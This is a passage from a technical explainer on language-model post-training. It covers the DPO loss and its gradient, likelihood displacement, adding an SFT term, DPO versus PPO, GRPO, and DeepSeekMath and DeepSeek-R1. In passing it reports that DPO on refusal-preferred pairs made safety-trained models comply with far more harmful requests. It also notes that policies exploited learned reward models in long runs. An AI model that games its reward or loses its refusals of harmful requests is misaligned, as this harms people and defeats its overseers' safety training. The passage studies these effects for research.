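The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the maths example, the pass rate is 0.25, and a verifier gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by 2.7 before rescaling, and the pass rate rises to about 0.48. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the pass rate exceeds 0.999.

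Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not use it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it disappears from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both. What remains of the reward, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, known as the implicit reward. The negative log-probability of a person's choice becomes

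$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the loss of InstructGPT's reward model, with the implicit reward as the score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, every reward function equals the implicit reward of exactly one policy, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so using the implicit reward excludes nothing important.

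### The gradient

A training step follows the negative gradient of the loss,

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The chosen answer gets a positive weight and the rejected answer a negative weight of the same size. As in the training of InstructGPT's reward model, both weights move toward zero as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

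Two correct and six wrong answers to the maths question form 12 pairs. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a weight of $0.5\beta$. Each correct answer appears in six pairs and each wrong one in two, so with $\beta = 0.1$ their total weights are 0.3 and −0.1. Policy gradient with the average reward as a baseline gives them weights of 0.75 and −0.25, which have the same three-to-one ratio. The first DPO step over all the pairs therefore points in the same direction as an RL step on the same eight answers. Later steps differ because RL samples new answers, while DPO keeps training on the original eight.

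The changing weight also keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-likelihood of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when". A log-likelihood can fall without limit, so making a rejected answer even less likely always improves the simpler objective.

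### The supervised part and the RL part

DPO is supervised in its data and its loss. The dataset is fixed, each pair of answers is labelled with the one a person chose, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts that choice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as reframing alignment as supervised learning. But the objective comes from RL, and so does the use of bad answers, which SFT would discard.

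SFT usually comes before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting the preference pairs from the SFT model that will serve as the reference. If the pairs come from another model, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers so that it gives them reasonable probabilities.

### The first experiments

The first test used film reviews, for which a sentiment classifier could serve as the true reward. GPT-2-large generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and the classifier's scores determined which continuation was preferred in each of the six possible pairs. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and other methods, at various settings. DPO reached the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, and even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly. Both methods have the same optimum, so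 DPO probably did better because PPO is hard to run well.

The second test used the Reddit summaries and human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a smaller study with human judges, DPO beat PPO in 58% of comparisons, while the SFT model beat PPO in 43%. Further fine-tuning on only the chosen answers hardly improved the SFT model, so the gain came from using the rejected answers too. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

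The dialogue experiment used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations with human preferences. Among the methods that needed little computation, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 preferred to the ones people had chosen in the dataset. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment had no proper comparison with PPO, because the public PPO model tested did no better than Pythia without fine-tuning.

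### How a falling loss can make good answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the chosen answer's log-ratio to −2 and the rejected answer's to −12. Their implicit rewards are then −0.2 and −1.2, which differ by 1, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. But the chosen answer is now only 14% as likely as it was before training. The loss would be the same for any other changes that left the chosen answer's log-ratio 10 above the rejected answer's.

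| | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Implicit reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both less likely | −2 | −12 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | 5 | −5 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Both more likely | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.313 |

When both answers lose probability, answers outside the pair must gain it, and the DPO loss does not directly limit which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a rewording of the chosen one.

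They reproduced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

This happens because of how a model computes the softmax inputs. At each position, it produces a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and each token has its own vector. A token's softmax input is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If those two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels.

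In an invented example, "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1.5, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives (−0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector changes the softmax input of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.84, 0.03 and 0.13. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both have lost probability to "Yes", the opposite answer.

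For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a public preference dataset. The likelihood of the chosen answers rose in low-scoring groups and fell in higher-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits between the two answers in a pair did not predict the effect.

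Their most worrying result came from safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two answers to each request, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so another model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

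Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. Displacement is most dangerous when both answers in a pair are good in the same way.

### Adding an SFT term

One repair is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, so that a fall in its likelihood raises the total loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

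$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and $\alpha = 1$ in their experiments.

They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and marked them by the final answer. For each problem, they formed ten pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. They also included the dataset's human-written solutions so that every problem had a correct one. The table gives test accuracy after one round of training.

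| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 |

SFT on the chosen solutions also made the rejected ones more likely, since the two have much in common. DPO alone made the chosen solutions less likely. Combining the two losses made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Running SFT first and plain DPO afterwards did not help, and accuracy was 60.3%. After four rounds with the combined loss, each on newly sampled solutions, accuracy reached 81.6%.

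The SFT term is weaker than the DPO term at first. For a 200-token solution its weight is 1/200, or 0.005, while the DPO weight with $\beta = 0.1$ starts at 0.05. Once the implicit reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by about 3, the DPO weight drops below 0.005 and the SFT term becomes stronger. The SFT term therefore matters most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

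The idea is as old as DPO. Liu and colleagues describe two methods from the same period, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that add a cross-entropy term on a good answer to a ranking loss. InstructGPT's likelihood term is a relative too, although it used pretraining text. ORPO, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the SFT loss the main term. It adds

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)},$$

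where $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage.

Researchers still use the combined loss. *TELLER* (2026), a method for matching table entries to a database, includes an SFT term to keep the chosen answer's likelihood from falling. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Pang and colleagues' loss beat plain DPO in its setting. But falling likelihood does not always mean worse answers, since a variant of DPO in *AIPO* (2024) improved performance while the log-likelihoods of both answers fell.

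Filtering the data can also work better than adding an SFT term. In the refusal experiments, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

### DPO against RL with a reward model

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led many academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They proved that every policy PPO can reach by maximising a fitted reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. In their example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0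 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but PPO's KL penalty rules it out because the reference model never produces the third answer.

The example depends on that exact zero, which a softmax never produces. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the theoretical difference disappears. In practice, the methods still differ because PPO samples answers from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO uses only the answers in its dataset.

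PPO did better than DPO in their experiments. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the model sampled 1,000 programs, which were filtered with public tests, and it could then submit ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4% and DPO none, because DPO's programs were often meaningless. That failure looks like severe displacement, although Xu and colleagues did not test for it or try an SFT term. Repeated rounds of DPO on new answers reached only 3.2%.

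PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6% within five attempts, and a basic PPO run with small batches cut this to 18.0%. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%. Someone with less time or computing power could easily have ended up with a model worse than the SFT one.

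The comparison also changes both the loss and the source of the answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by using the DPO loss throughout. Offline DPO trained on the original human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Online DPO did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes.

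This result is puzzling because the reward model learns only from the human comparisons, and sampling adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, RLHF and DPO have the same solution. They then tested possible reasons for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely improved it, so the benefit did not come simply from more training examples. The gap also remained when both methods used comparisons between the SFT model's own answers.

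They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and RL then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. If so, the online advantage should vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such tasks. Online training added about 1 point at most with two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward measured word overlap with a reference summary, where judging requires knowing the reference. Both results fit the explanation, but the tasks are artificial and other explanations could fit too.

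Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, examined why DPO's implicit reward often ranks new answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model. They doubted that this was because good answers are hard to write. To test this, they trained both kinds of model on a task where checking is much easier than solving: finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to its start. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the ordinary one, yet it could not produce a single valid route. They traced its usual weakness to its reliance on exact wording. It did worse than the ordinary model on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better when the topic changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

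Their result shows that DPO's implicit reward can learn to judge answers without the model first learning to write good ones. This weakens one argument against DPO but strengthens another, because it makes a low DPO loss poor evidence that the model writes good answers.

The main argument for DPO is that it needs fewer resources. It avoids the value network, the reward model and the sampling, and it works with public datasets of comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, uses it between SFT and RL. The evidence suggests that DPO's main disadvantage is the fixed dataset, since the same loss does much better on fresh answers from the policy. The programming results are harder to explain by the fixed dataset, because repeated DPO failed even with fresh answers and reliable tests. Pang and colleagues' success in mathematics suggests that adding an SFT term might have helped.

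### SFT as learning an implicit reward

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (NeurIPS, 2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT also learns an implicit reward. In one sense this follows from the definition, since with a frozen reference model, raising a demonstration's log-likelihood also raises its implicit reward.

The paper's claim is stronger: SFT solves a version of the problem behind DPO. The argument begins with a policy that should match the demonstrations while staying close to the reference model. An equivalent problem is to search for a reward function $r$ that minimises

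$$\mathbb{E}_{y^*}\big[f^*(-r(x,y^*))\big] + \max_\pi \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The function $f^*$ depends on how one measures the mismatch with the demonstrations. The second part is the RLHF objective, whose maximum is $\beta \log Z(x)$. For a measure called total variation, Wang and colleagues take $f^*(t) = t$, so the first part is minus the average reward of the demonstrations. Writing that reward as a log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$ makes the two $Z$ terms cancel, which leaves

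$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y^*}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x)}\right].$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$ and a constant, this is the SFT loss. However, the derivation uses $f^*(t) = t$, which for total variation holds only when $t$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and ordinary SFT does not keep the implicit reward within that range. The result is therefore better read as an analogy than as an exact equivalence.

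Swamy and colleagues proved a related result without this restriction for SPIN, a method that treats a demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. If the loss is linear in the gap between them, the average update equals the SFT update, because the model's own answers all get the same weight and their contributions average to zero.

In Wang and colleagues' formula, the reference model appears only as a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and nothing in SFT holds the policy near its starting point. They suggested a lower SFT learning rate to keep the policy closer. For Mistral-7B, they cut the rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ and left the DPO stage unchanged. This raised the model's win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following that corrects for length. For Llama-3-8B, a smaller cut raised it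 from 17.3% to 19.4%. A lower learning rate can help for many reasons, so these gains only weakly support the theory.

They also tried SFT losses derived from two other measures of mismatch, which keep the reference model in the gradient. Before DPO, these models scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with ordinary SFT at the reduced learning rate, but after DPO they scored higher. For Mistral-7B, they reached 23.1% and 23.6%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary SFT.

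## DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1: rewards compared within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a version of PPO without a value network. It samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters. A year later DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

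### The group-relative advantage

PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model scores only the finished answer and the value network has to predict that score at every token. Shao and colleagues replaced it with a group of $G$ answers to the same question. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

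$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage.

In the maths example, with two correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing by it changes the advantage of each correct answer from 0.75 to 1.73 and that of each wrong answer from −0.25 to −0.58. The table shows how these values change with the number of correct answers.

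| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success on a hard question gets a large positive advantage, and a rare mistake on an easy one gets a large negative advantage. Subtracting the average reward makes every advantage zero when all the answers earn the same reward. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change the advantages.

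The full objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \cdots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big\},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the likelihood ratio of its token $t$. The clipped term is the same as in PPO. Later researchers criticised both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

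The last term is the KL penalty. InstructGPT subtracted the penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it directly in the loss, so it does not affect the group's average. Shao and colleagues estimated it at each token with

$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.6 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model. InstructGPT's estimate, the difference in log-likelihood, is 0.18, and it would be −0.18 if the two probabilities were swapped. GRPO's estimate is about 0.02 in both cases and is never negative. The two estimates have the same average over tokens sampled from the policy, because the average of $u$ is 1.

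### DeepSeekMath's results

Shao and colleagues first trained their model with SFT on 776,000 maths examples. For RL they used about 144,000 questions from the SFT data, related to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled 64 answers to each question and took one gradient step on each batch. The policy being updated is therefore the same one that generated the answers, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

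This first version of GRPO took its rewards from a learned reward model, not directly from a verifier. A reward model can score two correct answers differently, so GRPO could favour one correct answer over another.

| Benchmark | After SFT (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

Scores on the Chinese benchmarks improved about as much as those on the English ones, although the RL questions came only from the English datasets. This comparison of RL with SFT is cleaner than InstructGPT's because every RL question had already appeared in the SFT data.

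RL made the model more reliable on questions that the SFT model could already solve in some of its attempts. When Shao and colleagues sampled many answers per question, the majority answer was correct more often after RL, but pass@k did not rise. They suspected that this was partly because they had used familiar questions and an ordinary sampling method, which gave the model little chance to find new kinds of solution.

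### Six methods in one scheme

The table below adds the weights for the maths example to *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of six training methods.

| Method | Source of the answers | Source of the reward | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A dataset of demonstrations | None | 1 for the textbook solution |
| RFT | The SFT model | Verifier | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | The SFT model | Verifier or human choices | At first, $0.5\beta$ and $-0.5\beta$ in each pair |
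| Online RFT | The current policy | Verifier | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| PPO | The current policy | Reward model | Set for each token with the value network |
| GRPO | The current policy | Reward model | 1.73 if correct, −0.58 if wrong |

The KL term adds $\beta(u-1)$ to GRPO's weights. For the token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, DeepSeekMath's setting of $\beta = 0.04$ makes this −0.007, which is far smaller in size than 1.73. The scheme can also include later methods such as negative-aware fine-tuning, a supervised method whose update matches GRPO's when training is on-policy.

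To see which differences matter, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in several of these ways. RFT and online RFT did about equally well at first, but online RFT pulled ahead later, when the policy had moved away from the SFT model and its answers differed more from that model's. GRPO did better still. Unlike online RFT, it makes wrong answers less likely and uses a reward model that gives graded scores. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

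DeepSeekMath also used a process reward model to score each reasoning step in an answer separately. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the later ones. This worked better than giving each answer a single score. In another experiment, the reward model was retrained on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of the older data, before RL continued. This improved accuracy further.

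### Groups of two and the link to DPO

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update has a simple form. Suppose a group has $m$ correct and $n$ wrong answers. Write $\bar s^+$ for the average log-likelihood gradient of the correct answers and $\bar s^-$ for that of the wrong ones. Without clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar s^+ - \bar s^-\big).$$

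*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a proof, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form that keeps the clipping. The difference $\bar s^+ - \bar s^-$ can be computed by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one, subtracting the wrong answer's gradient from the correct one's in each pair, and averaging the results. In the maths example, GRPO's update is 0.433 times this average over the 12 pairs. DPO likewise subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the preferred one's in each of its pairs.

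Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested groups of two answers, the smallest possible size. If one of the two is correct, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1, equal and opposite like the weights in DPO. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth as many sampled answers and 21% of the training time. Researchers had generally considered two answers too few because their average gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate.

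Group size in GRPO affects how much weight each question gets. Wu and colleagues argue that it affects only how precisely GRPO estimates the contrast between good and bad answers, which is true of the direction of the update on a single question. For a question with pass rate $p$, the average update is the expected contrast multiplied by $p(1-p)$ for groups of two, and by a factor that approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for very large groups. A question with a pass rate of 0.05 therefore gets 19% of the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5 when groups have two answers, but 44% when groups are very large.

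Groups of two are also often wasted because both answers earn the same reward. At a pass rate of 25%, this happens in 62.5% of pairs, whereas all eight answers earn the same reward in only about 10% of groups of eight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for questions with pass rates between 30% and 70%, and larger groups for hard questions, where both answers in a pair usually fail.

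The match with DPO is only partial. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with two answers whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only answers in the group, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks that gap to about 0.9. In DPO, other answers don't affect a pair's weight. The weight shrinks once the policy has learned to prefer the better answer, whereas GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards.

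In a group of two, rewards of 1.0 and 0.99 would also give +1 and −1. Only the order of the two rewards matters, as it does when a person chooses between two answers.

### R1-Zero: RL without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025; revised version published in *Nature* later that year) applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. They trained their first model, R1-Zero, without SFT. They suspected that training on human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking they do as they work.

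A short template told the model to write its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags properly. The training program checked answers by matching the final result in mathematics or running tests on code. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models here because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

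Training took 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The penalty coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the current policy became the new reference model, so the policy could move far from its starting point. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

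The answers also grew much longer. Words associated with checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. The reward was not based on length or checking, so the model must have learned these habits because they led to correct answers more often.

R1-Zero may already have learned some reasoning in pretraining, though. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematical reasoning and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have learned from that model's reasoning. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore produce a large gain without examples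 of that model's reasoning, although Qwen2-Math-7B was already specialised in mathematics and its final score was far lower than R1-Zero's.

Guo and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a smaller model. PPO did much worse with $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, but came close to GRPO with $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the value network's intermediate predictions. They argue that these predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reject what it has already written. The result suggests that GRPO mainly saves computing resources and tuning, since well-tuned PPO was similarly accurate.

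### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model followed instructions poorly. Guo and colleagues trained R1 in four further stages to fix these problems while keeping the reasoning ability. The table shows how the scores changed across three intermediate models, Dev1 to Dev3. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

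| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | Aider-Polyglot (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 1444 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 1534 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL with verifiers | 74.0 | 1687 | 25.6 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 44.8 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
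| R1 | RL with verifiers and reward models | 79.8 | 2029 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first stage was a "cold start", SFT on a few thousand long solutions. R1-Zero wrote most of the first drafts. Guo and colleagues kept the correct, readable ones, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used those as examples for a language model that rewrote the rest. People then checked the results. The SFT started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as R1-Zero's training had. The resulting model, Dev1, followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME.

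RL with verifiers recovered 15 of those points. To stop the model from mixing languages, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. They also widened PPO's clipping range from InstructGPT's $\epsilon = 0.2$ to $\epsilon = 10$. A token's likelihood ratio could then rise to 11 before being clipped, and it had no effective lower limit because a ratio cannot be negative. They found that a narrower range blocked the gradients of too many tokens.

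For the third stage, Guo and colleagues sampled several answers per question from the RL-trained model and kept about 600,000 correct ones, discarding those with mixed languages or long, messy paragraphs. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. Training on the reasoning examples is a form of rejection fine-tuning, except that they trained DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of the model that wrote the answers. Dev3 matched or beat Dev2 on all five measures in the table, so SFT had transferred the reasoning RL produced to a model that had not gone through RL. The largest gain was in code editing, probably because the dataset also included software engineering examples.

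The last stage mixed verifiable questions with general requests, and learned reward models scored the answers to the general requests. One model was trained to score helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, and another was trained to score safety on answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 25 points, while the score on AIME rose by less than 2. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to over-optimisation. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising as performance on programming problems fell.

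R1 scored about twice as high on AIME 2024 as DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2% after ordinary SFT and RL from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 followed instructions slightly better, with 86.1% on IF-Eval against R1's 83.3%. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, R1-Zero cost about $202,000 to train, and R1 cost another $92,000 including its SFT data. These figures exclude the far larger cost of pretraining.

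### SFT on R1's data, or RL, for smaller models

Guo and colleagues also used the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to train smaller models with SFT alone, a form of distillation. For comparison, they ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on one of the same pretrained models, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
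| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

SFT scored higher on every benchmark, with a lead of almost 26 points on AIME. After SFT on these examples, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

SFT still depended on RL in this result, because the demonstrations came from a much larger model that had learned to reason through RL. The smaller models might rarely or never have found such solutions by themselves. In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size was not the only obstacle and that a small base model can benefit from RL if it is already strong in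 mathematics.

Guo and colleagues did not run RL on the distilled models, although they expected that it could improve them substantially.

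## Changes to the group-relative formula: Dr. GRPO, DAPO and MaxRL

When other groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek's training, they found problems in GRPO's formula. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions from it. DAPO changes the clipping, the averaging and the choice of questions, and GSPO computes one likelihood ratio for each whole answer. MaxRL changes the goal from maximising the pass rate to maximising its logarithm, as supervised learning would.

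### Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation do not belong in the policy gradient. They removed both and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

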